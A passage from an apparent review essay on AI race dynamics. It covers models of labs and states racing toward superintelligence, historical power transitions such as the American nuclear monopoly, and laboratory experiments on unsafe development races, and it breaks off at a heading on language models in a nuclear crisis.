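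Katzke and Futerman use an example to show how racing can still look rational. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build their own. An agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building one to below 10 percent, which is why Katzke and Futerman emphasize verification so much. They expect verification to work because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That is optimistic, given Vaynman and Volpe's objection about dual use.

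The argument works best against people who expect a sudden, decisive military advantage, and much less well against a government that wants a lasting commercial lead or expects the advantage to build slowly. Someone can also consistently believe that superintelligence would be decisive and that its makers would probably keep control of it, since Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

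### Three labs and one prize

Companies compete for a commercial prize as well as a military one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the effect of that prize from the effect of shared danger. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three equal labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Going slower leaves more time for safety research but also means spending longer with dangerous systems. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three.

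One winner takes half of the industry's value, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with a third if all three are level. Gan compares the resulting race with a rule that sets the same research share for all three labs to maximise their joint payoff.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
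|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize worth a quarter of industry value | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Prize awarded regardless of speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan calibrated these scenarios by taking the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then choosing the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend 50 percent on research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce such a race, but does not estimate how strong it actually is.

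Delay costs a racing lab far more than it costs the industry. If all three labs delay by a month, their money arrives a month later and loses 0.25 percent of its value. A lab that delays alone loses another 2.5 percent because it is less likely to win the prize, and it removes only a third of the danger that a joint delay would. A racing lab therefore accepts a month's delay only if the same slowdown by all three would cut the cumulative danger by about 8.3 percentage points (3 × 2.75), compared with 0.25 under the common rule.

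Ending the contest for the prize closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule when this step is calculated first. If each lab first has to count all the danger its own speed adds, the risk falls to 33 percent, and ending the contest then closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The average of the two orders is 65 percent. When Gan sets the risk of catastrophe at full speed to 25 percent, that average falls to 44 percent. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, no contest strength reproduces the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates are not specifically for a takeoff at full speed.

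Competition gets worse as more labs enter the race. Two labs would spend 11 percent on research, while four or five would spend everything not reserved for safety. Snidal's result suggests that cooperation is easier with more actors, because each worries less about any one rival. In Gan's model, however, each new lab is another rival to take the prize from, and every lab then takes a smaller share of the danger into account. More competitors may therefore make individual deals easier and an industry-wide slowdown harder.

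In the model, a lab that slows down alone does little to reduce the risk. If it cuts its research to the common-rule level, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. The White House accord of September 2026 does not slow the labs either. It provides for safety audits but lets each lab choose its speed, so each still gains as much by going faster. Even if audits raised every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the labs would spend the other 75 percent on capability research, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. Under a common rule with the same safety share, it would be 4 percent.

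Publishing research has a much larger effect. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its own findings added. The labs would then slow to the pace set by the common rule, even if no one enforced it. Gan admits that labs actually publish late and leave things out, which restores some of the competition. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, so publishing could slow a race among American labs but also help Chinese labs catch up and alarm Washington.

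The exact figures deserve little weight, partly because the labs in the model earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period. This helps explain why the common rule cuts capability research almost to zero. A company that needed better AI models to pay its bills would be less willing to stop that research.

### Shared danger and hidden models

In Gan's model, the labs start level and choose their pace once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, and one of them can be ahead. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and once the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

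Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the maximum speed of development. If both firms slow to the pace of safety, each gives up profit growth of 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. Restraint cannot last if the risk from racing, suitably averaged, is below 0.5. A firm that slows while its rival keeps racing gives up 0.5 × 2 = 1, because the rival's progress hurts it in either case. If the averaged risk is above 1, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. If it is between 0.5 and 1, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

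In the restrained equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up. The leader allows this by slowing down or pausing, provided that safety research is not too far behind. The leader's choice depends on what it expects to happen after the follower catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival that will race forever ends up 1.5 percent worse off if it slows down until the rival catches up, so it keeps its pace. If both will hold back once they are level, the leader does better by slowing down. A challenger that wants the leader to wait should therefore make clear what it will do after catching up.

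Sharing the gains can remove the bad equilibrium, in which both firms race. Suppose an arrangement passes part of the benefit of each firm's progress to its rival, so that a firm's own progress is worth 1.5 to it instead of 2, and its rival's progress reduces its payoff by only 0.5. Each firm still gives up 0.5 in growth under mutual restraint, but racing stops being an equilibrium at a risk of 0.75 instead of 1. At a risk of 0.9, the firms could get stuck in a race without the arrangement but not with it.

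Secrecy can make restraint harder to sustain. AI companies often have internal models that are more capable than their public ones. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint then survives only if the delay is short enough. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, public information about capabilities often raises the risk. Their teams choose once, so a team that learns a rival is close can only cut corners, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and punish cheating.

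### What would weaken a challenger's motive

A challenger gains less by overtaking the leader if it already has access to good AI, if the winner has to share the gains, or if being first matters less. The leader may have reason to resist each of these conditions.

Access to the leader's technology makes second place more valuable. The leader loses least by renting out its models, since customers can use them without learning how to build them. But the leader can also cut customers off, so a challenger that fears coercion will keep building its own. Chips and open weights are harder to take back, so the challenger values them more and the leader worries more about sharing them. In Grieco's terms, the access that would best satisfy a challenger is also the most likely to leave the leader with a smaller gain than the challenger's.

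Benefit sharing divides the proceeds of the race without restricting the race itself. Windfall proposals, for example, would have AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. The more dangerous both sides think the race is, the less the winner has to share to make restraint stable. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 15, restraint becomes stable if the winner gives the loser slightly more than 10, because the difference between first and second place then falls below 60. A leader with a 70 percent chance of winning would expect to lose about 4 from this arrangement and would accept that loss to avoid the shared cost of 15. If the shared cost were only 5, the winner would have to give up 30. The same leader would then expect to lose 12 to avoid a cost of 5, so it would refuse.

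These calculations assume that the winner will share the gains, which the commitment problem makes doubtful. The challenger may therefore see a promise of future benefits as worthless. The leader could avoid that problem by providing chips or model access in advance, but it may refuse because this would strengthen the challenger before the race is over.

Giving a challenger too large a share can also lead to conflict. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, argues that war is least likely when the division of benefits roughly matches what each side could get by force. Suppose a challenger could expect 45 percent of the benefits from a fight in which each side loses value equal to 15 percent. Fighting is worth 30 to the challenger and 40 to the leader, so any division that gives the challenger between 30 and 60 percent is safe. At 20 percent the challenger has a reason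 to fight, and at 65 percent the leader does. If each side would lose only 5 percent through coercion, the safe range shrinks to between 40 and 50 percent. Sabotage that takes few resources and is deniable would make it harder to find a division that satisfies both sides. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, similarly finds that states can extend military restraint only until one of them would rather attack.

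Making first place less valuable does not require giving anything directly to a rival. In Gan's model, halving the prize cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. Rules that let customers switch easily between AI systems would reduce the prize somewhat. A leader that is pulling away would lose the most from such rules and would probably oppose them, while a leader that expects to be overtaken has reason to support them. If its chance of winning were to fall to 40 percent, the arrangement that transfers 30 from winner to loser would gain it 6 on average, even before counting the benefit of avoiding a race. The rising challenger would then have a reason to refuse instead.

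The two sides therefore find it easiest to agree on sharing when neither knows who will win. They would still have to choose among many possible agreements. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) points out that states must settle on one deal before they can enforce any. The longer a deal will last, the more each side gains by holding out for better terms, and the race continues while they bargain.

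## What past power shifts show

Race and bargaining models work out what states would do given assumed payoffs, while the historical record shows what they did when one was gaining on another. Most researchers who study this record ask whether war is more likely between states of roughly equal strength. Far fewer ask which side started the war, even though a link between parity and war would look the same whether challengers or leaders attacked.

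### Parity and the outbreak of war

Organski and Kugler tested power transition theory on the strongest states between 1860 and 1975, using gross national product to measure power. They split the period into intervals of about twenty years. For each pair of states competing for dominance, they recorded whether the two were equal in power, whether one overtook the other, and whether they fought a major war.

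| Relative power of the pair | No war | War |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, no overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, one overtakes the other | 5 | 5 |

Every war is in the bottom row, so on this evidence a major war required an overtaking, but only half of the overtakings led to one. The numbers are very small, because only four wars in the period met Organski and Kugler's definition of a major war, and at least two of the five war entries must therefore belong to the same war. The table also doesn't record who attacked. Organski had expected the challenger to attack before it drew level, but the wars in these data came after the overtaking. In *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, a review of the whole research programme, DiCicco and Levy (1999) named the timing and initiation of wars among the programme's weak points.

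Kim and Morrow, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), doubted that the moment of overtaking matters. They pointed out that the argument that rivals will make gradual concessions to a rising state applies equally whether that state is moving to 70, 100 or 130 percent of its rival's strength. In their model, a rising state is more willing to fight if it tolerates risk, dislikes the status quo and expects war to do it little damage. Their statistical analysis of great powers also showed that measures of a state's strength have to include support from its allies. Because declining powers look for allies, the real transition may come well after the rising state has passed its rival in domestic resources.

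Kim and Morrow also offer a reason why it is hard to say who begins the great wars. No government starts a war it expects to be long and bloody. They conclude that power shifts cause small wars, some of which spread. The First World War began with Austria's attack on Serbia and the Second with Germany's attack on Poland, and both grew because other powers had reasons to join in. The state that fires the first shot may therefore be neither the main challenger nor the dominant power. Kim and Morrow's model has separate conditions for the rising and declining sides, but they tested whether war broke out, not who began it.

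Lemke and Werner (1996), in *Power parity, commitment to change, and war*, used parity to measure the opportunity to fight and unusually large military build-ups to measure willingness. They took a larger build-up by the challenger than by the dominant state as a sign of commitment to change. Both conditions raised the probability of war among major powers and a selection of minor ones. Comparing the two build-ups partly answers the objection that contented states also arm when their rivals do, since a state that only keeps pace will not build more than its rival. However, a state that fears an attack might build more, and the study links the challenger's arming to war without showing that the challenger struck first. Lemke (2002) extended the approach to Africa, the Far East, the Middle East and South America, and found that parity and dissatisfaction were associated with war in all four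 regions, though more strongly in some.

Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, argues that the link between parity and conflict is largely an accident of how states form. New states tend to appear in clusters. Most of Spanish America, for example, became independent within about fifteen years, so neighbours started at similar levels of development and often with unsettled borders. Since relative power changes slowly, many of them have stayed roughly equal. When Gibler controlled for the conditions in which states entered the international system, the relationship between parity and military disputes from 1816 to 2001 disappeared. He found no relationship between parity and wars in that period.

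This result is strong evidence against treating 80 percent of a rival's strength as a general threshold for danger. It is weaker evidence against Organski's original claim, which was about the few most powerful states. But the evidence on those states is little more than the bottom row of the table.

### Who starts the war

Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, tested the declining side's motive directly. Earlier tests had used the power states actually had, but a preventive war depends on the power leaders expect a rival to have later. Bell and Johnson therefore forecast each state's power with a statistical model and estimated its future chance of winning a war. The higher that chance, the more likely the other state was to start a war against it.

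Of the main statistical tests, this one does the most to identify which side initiates, and it points to the side that expects to lose ground, which can be either ahead or behind. The test uses forecasts as a substitute for what leaders believed at the time, but leaders often misjudge their rivals.

Fogg (2009) reached a similar conclusion in *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, a student thesis at MIT. He used more than 571,000 observations of pairs of states between 1821 and 2001, and weighted each pair by distance and power, since France and Germany matter more to each other than Nicaragua and Madagascar do. He found that the revisionist state does not usually provoke the wars that accompany power transitions, and that faster shifts carry a higher risk of war. The sample is less informative than its size suggests, because nearly all of the observations are of states at peace,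 and the standard list contains fewer than a hundred wars between states since 1816.

Fogg was disputing Lemke's view that the rising state usually provokes the war even when the other side declares it. In 1870, for example, France, the threatened power, declared war on Prussia, the rising one, but Bismarck had edited a telegram for publication in a way he expected to provoke the French. A researcher who counts declarations will therefore blame France, while one who counts provocations will blame Prussia.

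Even if declining states start many wars, they may not start them when a rival has nearly caught up. *Unfair fights*, a study of how states respond when a rival seeks nuclear weapons, found that preventive conflict is most likely when a much stronger state faces one that is weak but rising. The stronger state can be nearly certain of winning with few losses, whereas a war between equals is a gamble that risks heavy losses. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 fits this pattern, as do the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The finding is more worrying for a small state with a promising AI programme than for China, which is far behind in chips but could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

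Dong Sun Lee examined fourteen power shifts among great powers over two centuries and concluded that whether they led to war depended mainly on the declining side's military strategy. A state that plans a war of manoeuvre expects to win quickly, while one that plans a war of attrition expects years of losses. In 1914, Germany feared Russia's growth, had a plan for a quick victory, and went to war. Russia fell behind Germany economically in the 1870s and 1880s but did not go to war with it. If Lee is right, the dangerous moment for AI may come when the leading actor believes it has found a fast way to disable a rival's programme, even if its lead is not shrinking unusually fast.

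### Allison's sixteen cases

The political scientist Graham Allison popularized the study of power transitions in his book *Destined for War* (2017). He identified 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. By his count, 12 ended in war. He called the pattern Thucydides's Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. Although Thucydides emphasized the ruling power's fear, the rising power started some of Allison's 12 wars.

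Much of the criticism concerns how Allison chose his cases. No agreed list of historical power shifts exists, so nobody knows what share of them his 16 represent. If he missed eight peaceful ones, which are easier to overlook than wars, the proportion ending in war would fall from 75 to 50 percent. Even if the 16 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 93 percent. His two cases since 1945, the Cold War and the rise of Germany within Europe after 1990, both stayed peaceful, so the older cases may be a poor guide to rivalry between nuclear powers.

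The coding is also open to dispute. Allison treats Japan in 1941 as a rising power that challenged the United States, but the American economy was four or five times as large as Japan's. The United States supplied about four fifths of Japan's oil until it cut off exports in the summer of 1941. Japan had less than two years of oil in reserve, and its leaders decided to fight while they still could. Japan had been rising for several decades, but when it attacked Pearl Harbor it expected to decline. One has to ignore the embargo to count the case as evidence that challengers attack. The case also shows that denying a rival something it cannot quickly replace can make an attack attractive, because the rival then has a reason to fight before it grows weaker.

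### Ability and resolve

Allison's count doesn't explain why some rising states fight and others don't. A recent extension of power transition theory adds two variables. One is whether the rising state has converted its wealth into advanced military capability, which can take decades because it requires tax collectors, engineers and a competent bureaucracy as well as money. The other is how much resolve the rising state sees in the dominant state, or hegemon, meaning its willingness to carry out threats and make sacrifices to defend its position.

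A rising actor should back down if it lacks advanced weapons and believes the hegemon is resolute. It should stand firm without going to war if it has the weapons but believes the hegemon is resolute, or if it lacks them but believes the hegemon's resolve is weak. It should escalate if it has the weapons and expects the hegemon to give way. Three cases illustrate these outcomes.

Spain backed down from a confrontation with Portugal in the 1490s. Portugal led Europe in ocean navigation, and by 1488 its ships had rounded the Cape of Good Hope. Spain had become a much larger power after the marriage of Isabella of Castile and Ferdinand of Aragon in 1469, but a war of succession and the conquest of Granada had exhausted its finances. When Columbus returned in March 1493, King João II of Portugal claimed the new lands, threatened war and prepared a fleet. The Spanish monarchs sent an envoy to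 ask him to hold back the fleet and made no threats in return. They obtained a favourable dividing line from the pope, then agreed to move it west in the Treaty of Tordesillas of 1494. The new line protected Portugal's route to India and gave it what became eastern Brazil.

In this case the leader, Portugal, made the threats, and Spain, the challenger, negotiated. Spain's weakness helps explain its restraint, but so does both sides' ignorance of what they were dividing. Neither knew that two continents lay beyond the line, so each could accept a division without knowing how much it was giving away. The case also doesn't fit power transition theory well, because Castile alone had several times Portugal's population. Portugal's lead was in a technology and the trade that depended on it, which makes the case more comparable to AI than its age suggests.

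Germany's rise was the one that ended in war. Its share of world manufacturing output grew from 4.8 percent in 1860 to 14.8 percent in 1913, while Britain's fell from 19.9 to 13.6 percent. Chancellor Bismarck had been fairly content with the European order, but Wilhelm II dismissed him in 1890, and in 1897 the foreign secretary, Bernhard von Bülow, demanded a "place in the sun" for Germany. Admiral Tirpitz began a large naval programme the following year, and by 1914 Germany had the world's second-largest navy.

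According to the extended theory, Germany escalated because it now had modern battleships and thought Britain would not defend the existing order. The naval part of this explanation is the weaker one. Britain still had about three dreadnoughts, the most modern type of battleship, for every two German ones, and in the last years before the war Germany had turned back to strengthening its army. British resolve is also hard to judge. Britain traditionally avoided European commitments, but it had reached agreements with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. A 1908 British warning that Germany might exploit British fears to extract concessions is better evidence of what people in London feared than of what people in Berlin believed.

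German leaders also feared Russia, which was rearming fast, and they discussed fighting it before it became too strong. In July 1914 they promised Austria-Hungary unconditional support against Serbia. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August, and Britain declared war on Germany the next day. Germany was rising against Britain but expected to decline against Russia, so the case fits both the theory that ambitious challengers start wars and the theory that powers afraid of decline do. A study that records only the rivalry between Britain and Germany leaves out Germany's fear of Russia.

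China is the intermediate case. Its economy, adjusted for lower Chinese prices, grew from 20 percent of America's in 1990 to 80 percent in 2010. Chinese leaders respected American resolve in the 1990s, especially after the United States sent aircraft carriers to the Taiwan Strait in 1996. They began to doubt it after the financial crisis of 2008, and by 2011 they took America's limited role in the Libyan war as further evidence that it no longer wanted to bear the burdens of leadership. When the United States announced a $6 billion arms sale to Taiwan in 2010, China suspended military exchanges. A retired Chinese general explained that China had put up with earlier sales "because we were weak, but now we are strong".

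China then pressed its claims in the East and South China Seas more forcefully, and founded or joined institutions that the United States did not control, such as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. But it remained in the World Trade Organization and did not attack Taiwan. According to the extended theory, China showed this restraint because converting wealth into advanced weapons takes a long time. China could build missiles to keep American ships away from its coast, but as late as 2017 it was well behind in fighter aircraft, despite decades of access to foreign technology.

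Nuclear deterrence and the value of trade would explain the same restraint, and a case with one outcome can't distinguish between these explanations. But the theory does make a testable prediction. China has since put hundreds of stealth fighters into service. If it closes the remaining gap and still doubts American resolve, the theory predicts armed escalation. Under the theory, the United States could discourage a challenge by delaying the conversion of Chinese wealth into weapons or by appearing more resolute. The theory leaves out the interaction between the two sides, so it doesn't cover how China might react to either policy. It can help predict when a challenger will push, but it can't establish that challengers push harder than leaders.

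### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest precedent for a decisive lead in a new technology is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. In bargaining theory, a leader that expects to decline has a motive for preventive war. The United States had that motive, since its advantage would shrink once the Soviet Union had the bomb.

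Some prominent figures argued that the United States should act before it lost its nuclear monopoly. In early 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, wrote that a ruthlessly realistic America would destroy any unfriendly state's capacity to make nuclear weapons before that state became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy. Winston Churchill, then out of office, privately urged the Americans to force a showdown while they still had the monopoly. President Truman never adopted such a policy, and in 1950 he publicly called preventive war a weapon of dictators.

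Moral objections mattered, but the military case was also poor. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948, and few aircraft that could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that a planned nuclear attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but would not make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning Western Europe. In terms of the earlier bargaining example, the United States had a large advantage but could not use it to settle the rivalry without unacceptable losses. Lee's distinction supports the same conclusion, since American planners could expect a long war of attrition.

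The Americans also thought they had more time. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence still considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. A government that expects its lead to last another four years has little reason to start a war now, so better intelligence might have made the period more dangerous.

The United States tried to preserve its lead by less violent means. In 1946 it proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, but it would give up its own bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections while the United States kept its arsenal. Also in 1946, Congress passed a law that barred the government from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Britain responded by building its own, which it tested in 1952.

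Because the Soviet Union was behind, it sped up its atomic bomb project and stole what it could. Stalin put the project under his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, within weeks of Hiroshima. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies supplied details of the American design, which Soviet scientists copied for their first bomb. Stalin kept a large army in Europe, which served as a deterrent until the bomb was ready.

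Stalin still confronted the West while only the United States had the atomic bomb. He withdrew from northern Iran under pressure in 1946, but in 1948 he blockaded West Berlin. His forces did not shoot down the aircraft supplying the city, and he lifted the blockade in May 1949. The historian David Holloway concludes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the American monopoly made Stalin more careful about war but less willing to compromise, because he did not want to look intimidated. In early 1950, after the first Soviet atomic test and the Communist victory in China, he approved North Korea's plan to invade the South. The bomb was only one of several changes that made the invasion look less risky, so the case is weak evidence that catching up made him bolder.

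During these four years, both sides escalated without going to war. The leader mostly withheld technology, while the challenger sped up its own work, spied and probed for weakness. Neither simple prediction fits, because the leader did not attack even though its monopoly was about to end, and the challenger neither attacked the leader nor waited patiently.

### From battleships to software

These shifts were slow, which limits what they can show about AI. Germany took half a century to overtake Britain in manufacturing, and China's economy took twenty years to grow from a fifth to four fifths the size of America's. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes economic shifts that are both large and rapid as exceedingly rare. The record therefore contains very few examples of the sudden leap that some forecasters expect from AI. Fogg's finding that faster shifts are more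 dangerous is worrying, but applying it to a shift over a few months assumes that a pattern from much slower changes continues at that speed.

In the earlier bargaining example, the declining side stayed at peace when its losses came gradually. But *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) uses a more general model to show that a slow but persistent shift can also cause a preventive war, sometimes after a delay. Several quiet years in the AI rivalry would therefore not prove that the danger had passed.

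AI models also differ from territory because a state can copy a model without taking it away from its owner. This makes theft more attractive than conquest, as it was for the Soviet bomb project. AI is easier to copy than the bomb was, because a thief who gets a model's parameters has the finished product and not just the design. Chips and data centres are more like oil or territory, since only one side can use a given chip at a time and a state that cannot buy chips may take years to make its own. Japan's reaction to the oil embargo is therefore more relevant to chip controls than to restrictions on access to models, although China has far more alternatives than Japan had in 1941.

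The statistical studies also measure wars and military disputes, while most escalation in AI so far has meant spending faster, accepting risk and denying inputs to rivals. A country can do many of these things without appearing in any of the datasets, and companies never appear in them. The 1946 American law that ended nuclear cooperation with Britain would not count as a conflict, but it pushed a close ally to build its own bomb.

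## Experiments and simulated crises

Historical cases rarely isolate one cause, because a state that is catching up usually differs from its rival in many other ways. In an experiment or a simulated crisis, researchers can give every player the same rules, change one condition and record every decision. But the players are paid volunteers, workshop participants or language models, and far less is at stake than in a government's decisions.

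### Risk-taking by those who are behind

Economists have long studied contests that reward people only for doing better than their rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) review this work in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* before reporting their own experiment. They find that people often take greater risks when they are unlikely to win otherwise and when the winner takes most of the rewards. The effect also varies with the rules of the contest, the gender of the players and whether they have just won or lost.

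Suppose one player is a point ahead with one move left. If both play safe, the trailing player loses. If only the trailing player takes a gamble that adds or subtracts two points with equal odds, that player has a 50 percent chance of winning, and a heavy defeat is no worse than a narrow one. The leader may have a reason to gamble too. If both gambles always turn out the same way, the leader can copy the trailing player and stay a point ahead. Petra Nieken and Dirk Sliwka tested a contest of this kind in the laboratory in 2010. People's choices depended on the size of the lead and on how closely the two gambles were linked, much as theory predicted. AI developers often bet on the same methods, so a leader may sometimes take a risk only because a rival has taken it.

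Professional weightlifting offers a test with larger rewards. Lifters announce the weight they will attempt, which lets researchers separate the risk they choose from how well they perform. Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero (2012) found that competitors just behind the leaders took the most risk, while those at the top and those far down the ranking took less. This pattern looks more like a patent race, in which distant followers give up, than like Roussel and colleagues' model, in which even a laggard with almost no chance keeps racing. But in weightlifting, as in most laboratory contests, a failed gamble harms only the result of the person who took it, so these studies don't show how people behave when their gamble could also ruin everyone else.

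### Bargaining when strength shifts

Contests leave out bargaining, which matters for the more hostile steps of escalation. Dustin Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) tests the commitment problem in the laboratory. Participants repeatedly divided a resource while their bargaining strength changed. They reached wasteful outcomes more often when further rounds were more likely.

This is the opposite of many repeated games, where the prospect of future dealings discourages cheating. In the earlier example of a declining state, the states valued a benefit one period away at 0.9 times the same benefit today, and fighting was worth 3 while the best credible peace was worth 2.8. If they valued the later benefit at 0.8 times instead, fighting would be worth only 1 to the declining side, while peace could be worth up to 2.2. Peace becomes the better choice because a side that cares little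 about later periods loses little by letting its rival grow stronger.

Tingley's experiment is closer to a direct test of bargaining theory than most historical studies, because its rules changed the players' strength. It supports the claim that people may fight when they cannot secure their future by agreement. It does not show how often real governments face shifts in power as clear as those in the laboratory. It also suggests that far-sighted leaders do not necessarily make AI competition safer. A government that thinks in decades has more reason to worry about a rival's rise than one that thinks only about the next election.

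### An AI race for two players

Fernández Domingos and Han asked online volunteers to play companies in a race for technological supremacy. In each round, two players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. A Safe move took a player forward 1 step and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

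Unsafe moves also earned more points in each round. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6. At the end, the winner, but not the loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Under the 60 percent maximum, for instance, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent risk.

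The table gives the average points a player could expect over a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules.

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
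| Safe once, then Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 17 | 17 | 17 |

Before collecting data, the researchers registered a prediction that people would play more safely under the 90 percent maximum than under the 60 percent one. They also predicted that a player's general appetite for risk, which they measured with a choice among six gambles, would be linked to Unsafe moves. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time.

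The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing how people had played in the first two. Its members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, which is significantly more often than the other groups in a simple comparison but not in the main regression, which covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. The groups also differed in nationality, with 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent group coming from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The regression adjusts for nationality, but it cannot adjust for every difference between groups that played months apart.

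### Did falling behind drive unsafe moves?

The claim in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han did not preregister. In one version of their regression, being further ahead makes an Unsafe move less likely, with a coefficient of −0.296 and a p-value of 0.048, just below the usual 0.05 threshold. A second version, which leaves out the player's first move, gives a coefficient of −0.238 and a p-value of 0.113, above the threshold. These coefficients apply only when both players had just chosen Safe.

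Whether a larger lead raises or lowers the odds of an Unsafe move depends on the player's own last move. The next table combines the coefficients of the first version to show how one extra step of lead changes those odds.

| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Change in odds for each step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −26% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +19% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +23% |

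After a Safe move, players who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. After an Unsafe move, players who were ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose Unsafe again. The difference between these two effects is statistically significant, but the paper doesn't report a separate test of the effect after each type of move. Players chose Unsafe more than half the time, so the paper's title describes the less common situation, in which a player's last move was Safe.

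A simpler regression, which assumes that position has the same effect in every situation, also casts doubt on the title. It found that players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, though the effect was not statistically significant. This is partly because Unsafe moves are faster, so people who like making them tend to get ahead. That also helps explain why winners had chosen Unsafe more often than losers.

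Even where laggards did choose Unsafe more often, the reason may have been the higher payoff for Unsafe moves rather than fear of falling behind. A player who expected to lose could collect that payoff without risking a setback. Under the 90 percent maximum, a player could even earn more by losing than by winning. Against a rival who always chose Unsafe, a player who chose Safe on the first move and Unsafe from then on would finish half a step behind and earn about 17 points, while the winner could expect only 12. In a real AI race, a reckless developer that came second could still cause an accident that harmed others.

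The rival's last move predicts an Unsafe move better than race position does. In the simpler regression, the odds of an Unsafe move were 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one, and the effect remained significant in the more complicated versions. But neither the rival's last move (p = 0.057) nor race position (p = 0.064) was significant in the type of model the researchers had preregistered, which gives each pair of players its own baseline. Some of the apparent imitation in the main analysis may therefore come from pairs in which both players took risks throughout, regardless of what the other did.

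The evidence supports a weaker claim than the one in the title. Players often responded to a rival's Unsafe move with one of their own, and those who had been playing safely may have been more willing to switch to Unsafe moves when they fell behind. But a player's position in this experiment depended on earlier choices, so researchers would have to give some players a head start at random to show that falling behind caused the change.

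Fernández Domingos and Han also modelled a population whose members copy the strategies that earn the most. Always playing Safe is never a stable strategy in this model. When the maximum risk of a setback is 90 percent, a rival who opened a nine-round race with one Unsafe move and then played Safe for the other eight rounds would win by half a step, with only a 10 percent risk of a setback. The stable strategy at that level of risk is to start Safe and then copy the other player's last move. A cautious AI developer may likewise need a way to respond to a rival's small safety breach, or the rival will face almost no penalty for it. The model's result follows from the rules of the game, though, and the version that best fits the experiment includes a great deal of random behaviour.

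### Language models in a nuclear crisis

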